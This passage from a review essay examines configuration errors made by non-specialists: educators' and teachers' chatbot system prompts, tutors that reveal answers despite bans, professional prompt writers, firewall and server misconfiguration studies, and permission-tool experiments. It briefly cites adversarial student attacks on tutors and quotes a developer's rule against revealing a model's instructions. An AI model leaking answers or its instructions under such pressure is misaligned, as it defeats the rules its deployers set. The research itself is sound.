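With *r* = 0.05 and *n* = 36, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.28 to 0.37. The data are therefore compatible with a modest benefit from testing, no benefit, or more failures among chatbots that were tested more.

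Testing could also appear useless in data like these even if it helps. Some educators probably tested more because their chatbot was ambitious or kept going wrong. Others may have found faults they didn't know how to correct, and testing helps only if it leads to a change. Xiao and colleagues think the main problem was what the educators tested, not how much. Their figures on misuse fit this explanation but don't confirm it, because six tested cases are too few to show whether testing for misuse prevented misuse.

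In the study, 75% of the chatbots' replies to end users were consistent with the behaviour described in their system prompts. This figure measures how closely the chatbots followed their prompts, regardless of whether the prompts were any good. If a chatbot had no rule about confidentiality and repeated something private, the reply might not count as a failure. A prompt with many rules also gives a chatbot more opportunities to fail, so a careful prompt writer could score worse than a careless one.

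For the same reason, the other 25% can't be used to estimate how often non-specialists' errors cause failures. The measure is good at detecting models that disobey their instructions but poor at detecting missing or wrong rules.

### When the rule was already there

The most common failure in this study's examples of misuse was that a chatbot meant to give hints gave the answer to a student who wanted it. Such replies made up 38% of the failures in conversations with end users but only 4% of those in the builders' own tests. In 92% of these cases, the system prompt already included an instruction not to give direct answers.

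Multiplying the two figures shows that in about 35% of all failures with end users, the chatbot gave an answer despite an instruction not to. The educator had foreseen the problem and written the obvious instruction, so a forgotten rule can't explain these failures.

A model that followed instructions more reliably would have withheld the answer when given the same prompt. Changing the configuration might also have been enough to prevent the failure. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) found in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* that tutors explicitly banned from revealing the answer differed greatly by model in how well they followed the ban, and that changes to the tutor's set-up also improved compliance.

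By this test, both the instructions and the model contributed to the failures, but the model deserves more of the blame where the rule was clear. Playlab let its users choose a model, but Xiao and colleagues did not report failures by model, so it is not known how many failures a better choice of model would have prevented.

Some of the rules may not have been clear. One prohibition given as an example in the study is "Never give the final answer directly". It might be reasonable to give the answer to a student who is still stuck after four honest attempts, and the word "directly" can be read as allowing that. The template's stock request for clear and concise responses could also make a model less likely to give long sequences of hints. Where either happened, an ambiguous or conflicting instruction contributed to the failure, but the study does not report how often this was the case.

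Most of these educators had not tried to get the chatbot to break their rule. A test would have exposed the weakness, but would have prevented the failure only if the educator had then found better wording, picked another model or decided not to release the chatbot. The lack of testing explains why the fault went unnoticed until students found it, but not why the model did not follow the rule.

The 92% also doesn't show that forbidding direct answers is useless or counterproductive. If coders judge replies against the prompt, a chatbot without this rule can usually give direct answers without being counted as a failure, so nearly all recorded failures of this kind will involve chatbots that have the rule. Judging whether the rule helps requires comparing chatbots with and without it.

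### A comparison from school classrooms

In *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied 16 teachers at schools in Washington state who used chatbots in 39 classrooms in spring 2025. The data cover 94 prompts and 1,479 conversations with 878 students. Each chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4o with a system prompt by education researchers and additional instructions from the teacher.

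Like the university educators, these teachers described the task better than the limits on the chatbot. About 81% of their prompts described the task in detail, and 64% stated when the student would be finished. Only 29.8% explicitly restricted the chatbot's behaviour, and none contained more than one kind of restriction. The most common was a ban on direct answers, which appeared in 19.6% of the prompts. One prompt mentioned academic integrity, and none mentioned privacy.

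Not every prompt without a ban should count as an error. The teachers knew that the researchers' system prompt already discouraged direct answers and that agreements between the schools and the platform covered privacy, so they could reasonably rely on those protections.

Even with the designers' rule against giving final answers, the chatbot gave one in 16.2% of conversations where the teacher had not added a ban, compared with 7.7% where the teacher had. A single sentence from a teacher thus seems to have strengthened the existing rule.

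The teachers chose whether to include the ban, so other differences between their lessons may explain part of the gap. Almost half of the conversations took place in English classes, where many tasks have no final answer to give away. A language model classified the conversations, and in a sample of 50 it agreed with a human coder 87% of the time on the most important categories. Two of the study's six authors work for the company that makes the tool.

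When a student asked outright for the answer, the chatbot gave one 26.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% otherwise. Liu and colleagues read the conversations in which a chatbot gave an answer and found that it had typically offered a long series of hints first. Some teachers might not consider it a failure to give the answer at that point.

These figures also show how misleading the 92% could be. If bans covered the same share of conversations as of prompts, the share of answer-giving that took place under a teacher's ban was

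(0.196 × 7.7) / (0.196 × 7.7 + 0.804 × 16.2) ≈ 10%

In the schools, only about a tenth of the answers came from chatbots with a teacher's ban, compared with 92% in the university study. Much of this difference is probably because Liu and colleagues counted every final answer, whereas Xiao and colleagues counted failures, which they judged largely against the prompt. Prompts with a ban were also more common in the university study, and students there may have put more pressure on the chatbots that had one. Neither percentage shows how well a ban works, but the comparison between 16.2% and 7.7% comes closer to showing it.

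Few conversations in the schools went badly wrong. Students stayed fully on the teacher's task in 71% of them, partly on it in another 28%, and left it entirely in fewer than 1%. The teachers received support that included seven weeks of training, weekly meetings with the researchers and a live view of their students' chats. They also wrote 17 prompts that no student used, perhaps because some teachers had tried a prompt and judged it unsuitable. A shop owner working alone has none of this support, so the results show what non-specialists can achieve under good conditions.

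### Whether experts work differently

Specialists share all these habits, so the habits don't count as evidence against non-specialists. In *How Do Teachers Create Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Yoo, Jin and Kim (2025) interviewed seven Korean schoolteachers, three of whom had built chatbots before. One of those three had been the lead software engineer on a project to build 101 chatbots. The researchers gave each of the four novices 40 minutes to build a chatbot on a commercial platform.

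The novices struggled with the initial design and technical matters, and teachers new to the technology often misjudged what a chatbot could do. The experienced teachers found it harder to make sense of their students' chatbot conversations. One said it took several rounds of changes to get a chatbot to offer suitable hints instead of answers.

The experienced teachers and the novices differed less in how they tested. All seven tested whatever occurred to them rather than following a plan, and two from each group checked how their chatbot handled inappropriate messages. However, the researchers stepped in when a novice skipped testing, which may have made the novices look more careful than they would have been alone.

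One novice didn't know how a chatbot should respond when a pupil swears. A machine-learning engineer would be no better placed to decide, because each school has to choose its own policy before a chatbot can follow it.

Professional software developers report much the same problems. Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had written prompts for use inside software. The interviewees had a median of 8.5 years of programming experience and had typically written about ten such prompts. Even those who had written dozens struggled to predict how a model would respond. Eleven of the 20 said they were not always confident in their understanding of the model, and one called the work "a science of faith". The researchers describe the developers' prompting as rapid and unsystematic, and found that the developers often could not tell which part of a prompt had caused a bad result.

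Some of the developers also addressed the model as though it were a person. To stop a model from revealing its instructions, one developer used a line that an amateur could easily have written, telling the model that they would both "get in a lot of trouble" if it did.

Unlike the ten people with the cooking chatbot, eleven of the 20 developers used numerical measures of performance, which requires trying a prompt on more than one case. But only three of the 20 described a chatbot, and the researchers found many of the participants through their own contacts. Like the cooking study, these interviews concern older models.

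People working in teams also have this problem. Subramonyam, Dieber and colleagues (2024), in *Content-Centric Prototyping of Generative AI Applications*, observed 39 designers, engineers and product managers in 13 sessions during the summer of 2023. The teams used a language model to prototype software for writing marketing material. They tended to fit their designs too closely to particular examples, which is similar to trusting a chatbot because of one good reply.

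Programming experience may have little to do with skill in writing instructions. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), professional developers wrote prompts for generating code, and a language model scored the quality of the prompts against a set of criteria. The correlation between a developer's score and years of experience was only 0.11. If the relationship is linear, experience accounts for about 1% of the variation in scores (0.11² ≈ 0.012). However, the scores don't measure how often the prompts fail in use.

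Evidence from related tasks on whether expertise helps is mixed. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) reviews studies of people who program or analyse data with a language model. In some, people with more programming experience benefited significantly more. In others, experience made no significant difference, and in one case experts did worse when they used AI. Experts tended to check the model's output more thoroughly, while less experienced people sometimes kept changing a prompt without getting closer to a solution. If this carries over to chatbots, expertise may help people notice errors more than it helps them avoid making them.

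Short training courses do not reliably improve results. In *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues (2026) had journalists write short texts with a language model before and after training in prompt writing. Afterwards the journalists felt more expert but found the model less helpful, and readers' judgements of the texts were mixed. The journalists were producing single texts rather than writing instructions for a chatbot that strangers would use, but the result is a reason to be careful about judging such courses by how confident participants feel.

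### The missing comparison

None of these studies shows that specialists' chatbots fail less often than non-specialists'. The studies that counted failures in real use, by Xiao and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, did not include a group of specialists. The interviews with experienced authors did not count failures.

The school study comes closest to a comparison. Students stayed fully on task in 79.5% of conversations with one computer science teacher's chatbots, the highest rate of any teacher, and in 64.3% with another's. The lowest rate, 53.3%, was in a vocational course. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to the subjects, students and classroom settings rather than to the teachers' ability. Two computer science teachers are also too few to support a conclusion, and a student going off task is not a safety failure.

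Specialists may still do better. They are more likely to know about prompt injection, to test with more than one example and to restrict a tool's permissions in software. The studies mostly observed people writing prompts, so they barely cover permissions, where security training might matter most. But a specialist from outside the school or shop may not know which answers would be wrong there, and so might make more errors that depend on local knowledge.

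A proper comparison would not need to be very large. Suppose 15% of replies from specialists' chatbots fail, compared with 25% from non-specialists' chatbots (both figures are invented). Researchers would need about 247 independent replies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. But replies from one chatbot share a prompt, so they tend to succeed or fail together. With 20 replies per chatbot and a correlation of 0.1 between them, each group would need 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many replies, or about 716. That means 36 authors in each group, which is far more than Yoo and colleagues interviewed but fewer than the 87 who took the course.

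To compare non-specialists with specialists, researchers would have to give both groups the same model, platform and starting template, and test their chatbots with the same users, including some who misuse them. Before seeing the prompts, the researchers would also have to ask participants what they wanted their chatbots to do, and judge the replies against those answers. If they judged replies only against the prompts, they would miss failures caused by rules that participants forgot to include. Xiao and colleagues plan to have their next group of educators build a chatbot before the course begins. That could show what the training changes, but a comparison with specialists would still require recruiting some.

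## Studies of firewall and system configuration errors

Nobody has compared chatbots configured by specialists with chatbots configured by other people. However, several older studies examined the errors that professional administrators made when setting up companies' firewalls, servers and storage.

A firewall is a device or program that controls which traffic may pass between networks. Its rule set is a list of instructions, each specifying a source, a destination, a type of service, and whether to allow or block the matching traffic.

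### Thirty-seven corporate firewalls

Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, published what he believed to be the first count of errors in real corporate firewall rule sets. His paper *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) analysed 37 rule sets from 2000 and 2001, all for Check Point's FireWall-1. They came from research laboratories, network security consultancies, and companies in fields such as finance, energy and healthcare.

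Wool did not know what each organisation wanted its firewall to allow, so he checked, as an outside auditor would, for 12 settings that broke widely accepted guidelines. These included letting any type of service in from outside, managing the firewall over an unencrypted connection, and allowing more than five machines to manage it.

Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Almost 80% let any service in, which Wool called a gross mistake. Only one firewall had just one error.

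Firewalls running older versions of Check Point's software averaged 9.63 errors, compared with 7.17 for newer versions. Check Point had made the defaults safer in version 4.1 by switching off three risky settings and adding a wizard that would avoid two more errors. Together, these changes could have prevented five errors per firewall, but the actual drop was about half that. Wool thought the most likely reason was that the new defaults helped only people who installed a new firewall or wrote a new policy from scratch. When a company upgraded, the software converted the old rules along with their faults. The comparison is rough because, judging by the study's percentages, only eight of the 37 firewalls ran the older versions.

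Wool expected firewalls on Sun computers to have better administrators and fewer errors, because they cost the most and were typical of larger organisations. If anything, they had more errors than firewalls on the cheaper Nokia and Microsoft systems. He thought it unlikely that the Sun administrators knew less. Their firewalls tended to have longer histories, more complex rules and a succession of people working on them. The evidence is indirect because Wool had no data on the administrators' training and inferred their expertise from the price of the equipment.

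Complexity predicted errors better. Wool measured it by adding up the number of rules, the number of objects (named machines or groups of machines that the rules refer to) and the number of possible paths between the firewall's network connections. The average firewall scored 1,121, while all the firewalls with three errors or fewer scored under 100. However, two of the firewalls that scored under 100 had at least six errors.

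### A formula for the expected number of errors

Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the count with 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco PIX. This time he looked for 36 errors that could occur in either vendor's product. He set thresholds for services such as web traffic, which are dangerous only when they reach the wrong machines. A company needs to let visitors reach its web server, but a rule that lets them reach more than 256 addresses is almost always badly written.

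The firewalls were still poorly configured. For example, 42% let in Microsoft's file-sharing services, which several internet worms had used to spread, and more than 60% had a rule that allowed any service to any destination.

Wool also needed a measure of complexity that worked for both vendors. For a Cisco firewall he took the number of lines in the configuration file and subtracted 50 for standard text. For a Check Point firewall, firewall complexity (FC) is

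FC = (rules × interfaces) + objects

where an interface is one of the firewall's network connections. Fitting a line to the data from both vendors gave

errors ≈ 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10

The Check Point firewalls had medians of 79 rules, 4 interfaces and 572 objects. A firewall with those values would have an FC of 79 × 4 + 572 = 888. The logarithm of 888 is about 2.95, so the formula predicts 8 × 2.95 − 10 ≈ 13.6, or about 14 of the 36 errors.

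That firewall is hypothetical, because the three medians may come from different firewalls. The median FC of the Check Point firewalls was somewhat higher, at 1,117, but the formula gives about 14 errors for that value too. The actual median number of errors was also 14, according to Wool's longer 2009 technical report, *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*.

The formula predicts 6 errors at a complexity (FC) of 100 and 22 at 10,000, with eight more errors for each tenfold increase. Wool concluded that complex rule sets are too hard for administrators to manage and recommended several small firewalls instead of one large one.

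His counting method probably explains part of the pattern. He counted each type of error once, however many rules caused it, so a longer rule set had more chances to contain each type. Suppose, for illustration, that every rule has a 1% chance of letting in some risky service. A set of 10 rules then has about a 10% chance of containing that error, and a set of 200 has about an 87% chance, even if the same person wrote both with equal care. The longer set is still more dangerous for the company, but its length may not have confused anyone.

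The Cisco firewalls had a median of only 6 errors, and they had about five fewer errors than Check Point firewalls of similar complexity. Yet Cisco's product was harder to learn, and many administrators had to type commands instead of using a graphical screen. Wool thinks the difficulty encouraged people to keep their rule sets small. The harder product may also have attracted more skilled administrators, in which case the result would be evidence that expertise helps. His data can't separate the two explanations. The largest Cisco firewalls were about as bad as the worst Check Point ones, though only five of them were that large.

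In the later study, firewalls running newer software versions no longer had fewer configuration errors, for either vendor. Wool attributed the earlier improvement to Check Point's better defaults for its global options, on which eight of his original 12 errors depended. The 36 errors in the later study all depended on rules that administrators wrote themselves. The better defaults did not affect those rules, and neither vendor had changed how the rules worked.

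### Weaknesses in the firewall counts

Both samples probably make firewalls look worse than they were. The organisations had chosen to pay for an audit or auditing software, and some felt that their rules had become too complex to manage. Wool acknowledged this bias. He defended his findings by citing colleagues' experience and the spread of worms that a well-configured firewall could easily have blocked.

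Counting errors against general guidelines could overstate or understate the real number. The most common error in the later study was letting more than 256 machines send email directly to the outside world, but Wool concedes in the technical report that this may be appropriate for a small company. A rule set could also pass all 36 checks and still let a supplier into the payroll system, because general guidelines don't cover what a particular company wants.

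Wool also had a commercial interest as co-founder and chief technical officer of AlgoSec, which sells software for analysing firewall rules. The rule sets in the later study came from companies that used AlgoSec's product. He disclosed his position and published his definitions of the errors, but few other researchers could repeat the count because companies keep their rule sets secret.

More recent figures come from sellers of similar tools and have the same weakness. For instance, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Firewall Failures Expose Cracks in Enterprise Security as FireMon Sounds the Alarm*, FireMon reported that 60% of enterprise firewalls failed high-severity compliance checks as soon as its software evaluated them.

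### The claim that 95% of firewall breaches come from misconfiguration

Wool counted risky settings and did not study break-ins. But in an eWeek article, *How to Determine Your Firewall Rule Set Complexity*, he introduced his findings by claiming, without giving a source, that misconfigurations cause more than 95% of firewall breaches and flaws in the firewalls cause the rest.

The claim closely matches a sentence that AlgoSec quoted on its blog in November 2010 from a short paper by Gartner, a research and advisory company. Gartner was advising companies to buy all their firewalls from one vendor because it considered administrators' errors a greater danger than flaws in any one product. flyingpenguin's *Firewall Rule Complexity Studies* (2011), a post on a security blog, criticised both this advice and Wool's small sample, and noted that Gartner charged $95 for the paper. It also reproduced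 a June 2003 message in which somebody preparing marketing material asked a security mailing list for a quotable statistic on misconfigured firewalls.

The number has since changed as others repeated it. Wickert (2015), who worked for AlgoSec, gave it as 95% in *5 Most Common Firewall Configuration Mistakes* and attributed it to Gartner research. It later became a forecast of 99%, which Journal of Cyber Policy's *Firewalls in 2020* reported as Gartner's projection through 2023. SonicWall, which sells firewalls, restated the forecast as a present fact, writing that, according to Gartner, misconfigurations cause 99% of firewall breaches.

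None of these versions gives a number of breaches or a method for deciding what caused each one. Gartner may have had evidence that it did not share, but no published data support the figure, and a forecast is not data. Wool's studies don't provide that evidence either, because a firewall with 14 errors may never be breached, and an attacker who does get in may not have used any of them.

Any such percentage would also depend on what counts as a misconfiguration. When attackers stole the personal data of more than 140 million Americans from Equifax, a credit-reporting company, they exploited a programming mistake in software that Equifax used. Equifax had not installed a patch that had been available for months. Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations*, treat the breach as a misconfiguration for that reason.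 By the counterfactual test, the programming mistake and the missing update were both causes, since either correct software or a prompt update would have prevented the breach. A researcher who counts every missing update as a misconfiguration will attribute most attacks on known flaws to misconfiguration.

### Configuration errors in servers and storage

Studies based on actual records from other systems give much lower shares. According to *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013), a major storage company traced 27% of its customer support cases to configuration. Chen and colleagues attributed 24.5% of high-severity incidents in Microsoft's AI services to configuration, a similar share. Neither figure concerns break-ins, so they don't refute the 95% claim.

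Yin, Ma and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems*, examined 546 real errors, 309 from a commercial storage system and 237 from four open-source systems, including the MySQL database and the Apache web server. Depending on the system, 70.0% to 85.5% of the errors were mistakes in parameters, the named settings that control a program. Of these parameter mistakes, 38.1% to 53.7% were illegal values, which broke a rule about format or range. Multiplying the low figures together and the high figures together gives a range of 27% to 46% of all errors that were illegal values, which an automatic checker could have caught before they did harm.

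Such a checker would find far fewer errors in a chatbot's configuration. It could detect an unfilled blank in a template or a model that the provider has retired, both of which occurred in the studies of educators and websites. But a system prompt has hardly any illegal values, because the model accepts any sentence. The checker would not flag "Customers have 60 days to return a purchase", even if the shop allows only 30.

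Yin and colleagues also found errors that checking a single setting would miss. Between 12.2% and 29.7% of the parameter mistakes were inconsistencies between settings. Between 21.7% and 57.3% of all errors involved settings outside the system being studied, some of them on another machine. The old returns policy is a similar error, because the prompt and the document may each look fine until someone compares them with what the shop has decided.

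### Blaming the person who typed the setting

Xu and colleagues argue that software developers do too little about configuration errors because they regard them as the users' fault. These users are mostly people who install and run servers, so their position is like a deployer's. Xu and colleagues don't deny that users make the errors, but they point out that a setting is wrong only because it doesn't match the developers' requirements, which users often can't see.

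One commercial storage system accepted only lower-case letters in a certain name. A customer typed part of it in capitals, and the system failed to recognise the storage. Finding the cause took 75 rounds of communication with the customer, and other customers made the same mistake although two documents explained the rule. In another case, OpenLDAP, a program that stores directories of users, crashed if the administrator set one parameter above 16. The manual did not mention the limit, and the only error message was a generic "segmentation fault". When the researchers reported the problem, a developer refused to change the program or the manual because the setting was invalid.

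Both failures had two causes under the counterfactual test. A correct setting would have prevented them, but so would a program that accepted capitals or explained the limit.

To find more problems of this kind, the researchers built SPEX, a tool that reads a program's source code and works out what each parameter requires, such as a whole number between 4 and 255. It then breaks these requirements on purpose and observes how the program reacts. In one commercial and six open-source systems, SPEX found 743 cases in which the program reacted badly, for example by crashing or failing without explanation. Developers confirmed or fixed 364 of them. The developers of Squid, a program that relays web traffic, redesigned part of it, which improved more than 150 parameters.

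A chatbot vendor could apply the same principle to the settings its own code controls. Kaya and colleagues found plugins that fed customers' reviews to the model without showing owners the retrieved text, so the owners were as badly informed as OpenLDAP's administrators. SPEX would not help with a system prompt, though, because no line of code in a language model specifies which instructions the model can follow.

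### Permissions in cloud systems

Recent research on cloud computing suggests that access rights remain a common difficulty. Kubernetes is software that runs and coordinates programs across many machines. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) sorts 2,613 posts about it from Stack Overflow, a programming help site. Access and privileges made up the largest category, with 23.8% of the posts, and encryption and permission management accounted for another 20.3%.

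These are shares of the questions people asked, so they may not match the shares of errors people made. The most dangerous errors may be underrepresented, because a permission that is too broad may cause no visible trouble until an attacker or an AI agent uses it, while one that is too narrow stops something from working and prompts the person who set it to look for help.

Operators struggle even when good advice exists. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (2025) analyses 316 questions about hardening systems (closing off ways to attack them). Many came from operators who had trouble finding, understanding or following established measures. The study recommends secure defaults and better documentation, much as Wool's results would suggest.

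### Operators' accounts of their own errors

Dietrich and colleagues asked system operators, the people who run an organisation's computers and networks, why they made configuration errors, because settings and support records don't show the reasons. They interviewed six operators and then surveyed others in the summer of 2017. Of the 221 current and former operators whose answers they analysed, 76.9% said they had misconfigured something in a way that affected security. The share rose to 88.7% when the questionnaire listed specific examples. About 31% said at least one of their errors had led to a security incident.

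The survey also asked what had contributed to the misconfigurations that operators had come across, whether their own or other people's.

| Contributing factor | Operators who had encountered it |
|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 78.7% |
| One person with sole responsibility | 76.9% |
| Lack of experience | 75.6% |
| Insufficient quality assurance | 73.3% |
| Unqualified leadership | 39.4% |
| Financial decisions | 30.8% |

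The 78.7% in the top row is the share of operators who had seen lack of knowledge cause a misconfiguration, not the share of misconfigurations it caused. An operator who had seen this once in 20 years counts the same as one who sees it every week, so the figure is weaker evidence that untrained people are the problem than it first appears. A misconfiguration could also have several of these causes at once. A beginner who doesn't know a rule does less damage if a colleague checks the work, which is why Dietrich and colleagues recommend that a second person check sensitive changes.

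The operators who lacked knowledge were professionals. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in security, cites similar findings for people who configure Kubernetes and for network operators who route internet traffic. Knowing how to run one kind of system evidently doesn't teach someone everything they need to run another. The software developers who put scraped text in the wrong place in chatbot plugins had the same difficulty.

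The survey is limited by its reliance on self-reports from volunteers, almost half of whom worked in Germany. Operators with a story to tell may have been keener to answer, and respondents seemed readier to report other people's basic errors, such as weak passwords, than their own. Of the respondents, 77.4% agreed that "blameless postmortems", incident reviews that don't try to find a culprit, help to uncover important problems. If operators hide their errors for fear of punishment, a company's explanation of a chatbot failure may be incomplete even when the company is trying to be honest.

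### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

Some of the firewall findings also apply to chatbots. Defaults matter in both, since most website owners kept the vendor's template with few changes. Old settings also survive improvements to the product. When the maker of the most popular chatbot plugin replaced its templates with stricter ones, owners who had copied the old text still had it, just as companies that upgraded their firewalls kept their old rules. Olive's birthday scripts and Grok's retired instructions were also inherited text.

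The link between complexity and errors also applies to prompts, but for a different reason. A firewall applies its thousandth rule as reliably as its first, so a long rule set fails only if someone has written a bad rule or combined good ones badly. A language model can break a correct rule because the prompt contains too many others, as GPT-4o did in tests by Yang and colleagues. Wool's formula therefore can't predict the number of errors in a prompt, even if there were a way to count its "rules" and "objects".

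Firewalls are deterministic, so the same rules always treat the same traffic the same way. An auditor can work out from the rules alone what a firewall will let through, which is how Wool could assess 84 of them without sending any traffic. The owner of a chatbot has to test it with many questions and can never test every wording. A firewall also cannot compensate for a rule its administrator forgot, so the configuration is entirely to blame for the omission, whereas a good model might have inferred the missing rule.

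Firewall auditors also have agreed standards. Wool could refer to guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and to the payment-card industry's security standard. He set his thresholds partly by judgement, but few experts would defend a rule that lets any service in from anywhere. System prompts have no comparable list of forbidden sentences, and a rule that is essential for a school's chatbot may be pointless for a shop's. Cloud companies are also ahead in reporting failures. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 incident reports from five cloud systems, with 911 root causes, while the organisations behind most of the well-known chatbot failures have published no full explanation.

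The comparison works best for permissions, because ordinary software enforces them. An auditor could check the limits on a chatbot's tools much as they would check firewall rules. The comparison is weakest for the wording of instructions, the part of the configuration that non-specialists most often write.

Professionals evidently make configuration errors in large numbers, which is evidence against attributing the errors simply to non-specialists. Wool's sample included security consultancies, and the people in the survey ran computer systems for a living. However, none of these older studies included a group of amateurs, so amateurs might still do worse.

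A professional may also have little experience or training. Dietrich and colleagues interviewed a network engineer at a large public healthcare provider who had once misconfigured a firewall and exposed many internal hospital systems. He was fairly new out of school at the time and had received very little training, and his manager expected staff to work things out for themselves.

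## Experiments on tools and practices that help people write rules correctly

Software that showed the hospital engineer what his firewall would expose might have prevented his error, as might better training. Researchers have tested such software for about twenty years, first with file permissions and privacy policies and more recently with chatbot instructions. Some studies measured whether people liked a tool, and others whether they wrote more accurate rules with it. Neither result guarantees that the finished system will fail less often in use, and failures in use are much harder to measure.

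### Two rules that conflict

Most programs for setting permissions display a list of rules. *Expandable Grids*, a project page from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, explains that such a list doesn't show who belongs to which group or whether two rules conflict. The person writing the rules has to work out both.

Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, give an example from Microsoft Windows. Jana, a teaching assistant in an invented music department, needs to edit a handout. She belongs to two groups, one allowed to access the file and one denied access. Someone who wants to let her in will naturally add a rule that Jana may read and write the file. The permissions screen then lists her as allowed, so the job looks finished, but she still can't open the handout.

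When rules for different people or groups conflict over the same file, Windows follows the one that denies access. The rule denying access to Jana's group therefore overrides the new rule allowing her access. To let her in, the person setting the rules must either delete the group's rule, which may let other members in too, or remove Jana from the group, which may change her access to other files. Windows can display the permissions that result from all the rules, but only after three clicks. Many people in the experiment wrongly assumed they had succeeded.

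### A clearer display or a better rule of precedence

The Expandable Grid was meant to make such mistakes visible. It lists people and groups along the top and files down the side, and the square where they meet is green if access is actually allowed and red if it isn't. Reeder, Bauer and colleagues tested the grid on 36 people and reported that it "vastly outperformed" the Windows XP screen (*Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies*, 2008). The participants were engineering undergraduates who worked through 20 tasks, according to a set of course slides by Endert (*Visualization*, 2009).

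Bauer (2009) explained in *Why Usability Can’t Be Just Skin Deep* that the grid in that experiment changed both the display and the way conflicts between rules were resolved, with the most recent rule taking precedence. The improvement could have come from either change or both.

The experiment with Jana separated the effect of the display from the effect of the method for resolving conflicts between rules. The 54 participants were students of science, engineering or mathematics who had never been system administrators. A third used the ordinary Windows screen, a third used the grid with Windows precedence, and a third used the grid with a new method in which the more specific rule takes precedence, so a rule that names Jana overrides a rule for her group. After about ten minutes of training, everyone changed permissions on a simulated file server with roughly 500 users and groups and 500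 files and folders.

The table shows the percentage of participants who completed each task correctly.

| Task | Windows screen, Windows precedence | Grid, Windows precedence | Grid, specific rule wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles keeps his own access when he joins a group that is denied it | 0 | 6 | 56 |
| Kent loses his own access in a similar situation | 78 | 88 | 50 |
| Lance is shut out of a folder, although his group may open one file in it | 0 | 39 | 94 |
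| Adria keeps access in a conflict like Lance's | 39 | 83 | 61 |
| Jana gains access despite her group's rule | 44 | 11 | 89 |
| Pablo gains access in a conflict like Jana's | 39 | 22 | 72 |
| All six tasks | 33 | 42 | 70 |

The clearer display raised overall accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and the new precedence added almost 29. In Jana's case, the grid with Windows precedence got 2 correct out of 18, against 8 out of 18 for the ordinary screen. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The grid may not have been harmful, but it clearly didn't help. If participants clicked Jana's red square to allow access, it stayed red. They could see that she was locked out, but probably not which group rule was responsible.

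*More than skin deep* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2011), the published version of this study, concludes that an interface cannot correct every problem caused by the way rules combine.

The new method also has a drawback. Kent was supposed to lose his access, but under the new method his personal permission survived the group's ban unless the participant noticed and removed it. Only half completed the task correctly. This mistake leaves a file open to someone who shouldn't see it, whereas a mistake in Jana's case only locks out someone who should have access. Reeder and colleagues balanced their tasks so that neither method had an advantage by default, and they had no data on how often each situation arises in real offices, so the overall figure of 70% isn't an estimate of accuracy at work.

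Someone who writes a system prompt has neither of these aids. The instruction hierarchy settles conflicts between the deployer and a customer, but not between two of the deployer's own instructions. Suppose the kitchenware shop's prompt contains "never discuss refunds" near the top and "explain our returns policy when asked" further down. The owner probably means the second instruction as an exception to the first, as the person adding a rule for Jana did. A provider could train its models to treat specific instructions as exceptions to general ones. The file experiment suggests that many people who write rules expect this, but Kent's case suggests that it would sometimes weaken a ban the owner meant to be absolute.

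### Rules written in ordinary sentences

SPARCLE, an IBM prototype, let people write an organisation's privacy rules in ordinary English. That is closer to writing chatbot instructions than setting file permissions is, because permissions only allow or deny access. *Designing a Privacy Management Tool* (Brodie, Karat and Karat, 2005) tested SPARCLE's methods on 36 employees of a large IT company who had never written privacy rules.

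Each participant wrote rules for three scenarios, set in health care, government and banking. They wrote the first set in any form they liked. For one of the other two sets, they wrote sentences using a template that listed the parts of a complete rule, and for the other they chose each part from a list. A complete rule had to specify who may do what with which data and for what purpose, and some rules also had a condition or an obligation. A scenario with five rules, one condition and one obligation thus had 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 parts.

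Participants got 42% of the parts right when writing freely, 75% with the template and 80% with the lists. The template did not slow them down. They averaged 814 seconds with it and 910 without it, a difference that may be due to chance.

Everyone wrote freely first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Brodie and colleagues attribute most of it to the methods, because participants got no feedback between tasks. This is fairly good evidence that a template with the right slots helps beginners write more complete rules. It is also consistent with the university educators' behavior, since they mostly filled in the slots their template provided.

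Conditions were the exception, as neither method significantly improved on free writing for them. Both methods did help with obligations, which were just as rare in the scenarios. Chatbot authors most need help with conditions because, as Yang and colleagues found, models are poor at guessing them.

Participants' satisfaction with the quality of their rules was a poor guide to how much the template and lists helped. The share of correct parts almost doubled, but on a scale from 1 (most satisfied) to 7, average satisfaction improved only from 4.0 for free writing to 3.3 for the template and 3.4 for the lists.

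SPARCLE could also point out gaps by analysing each sentence and displaying "none found" where a part was missing, such as the purpose for which staff may use a customer's address. Privacy professionals who saw the prototype liked the idea of checking their existing policies this way. They rated its value at an average of 5.39 out of 7 in the first round of design and 5.55 in the second. But the software for analysing sentences was still unfinished, and these sessions measured only the professionals' opinions of the prototype.

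A chatbot vendor could provide a similar form for policy rules, with slots for the customer, the request, the time limit and any exceptions. A rule like "Be generous with returns" would visibly leave the time limit slot empty. The form would still accept an outdated limit of 60 days, because the slot would be filled.

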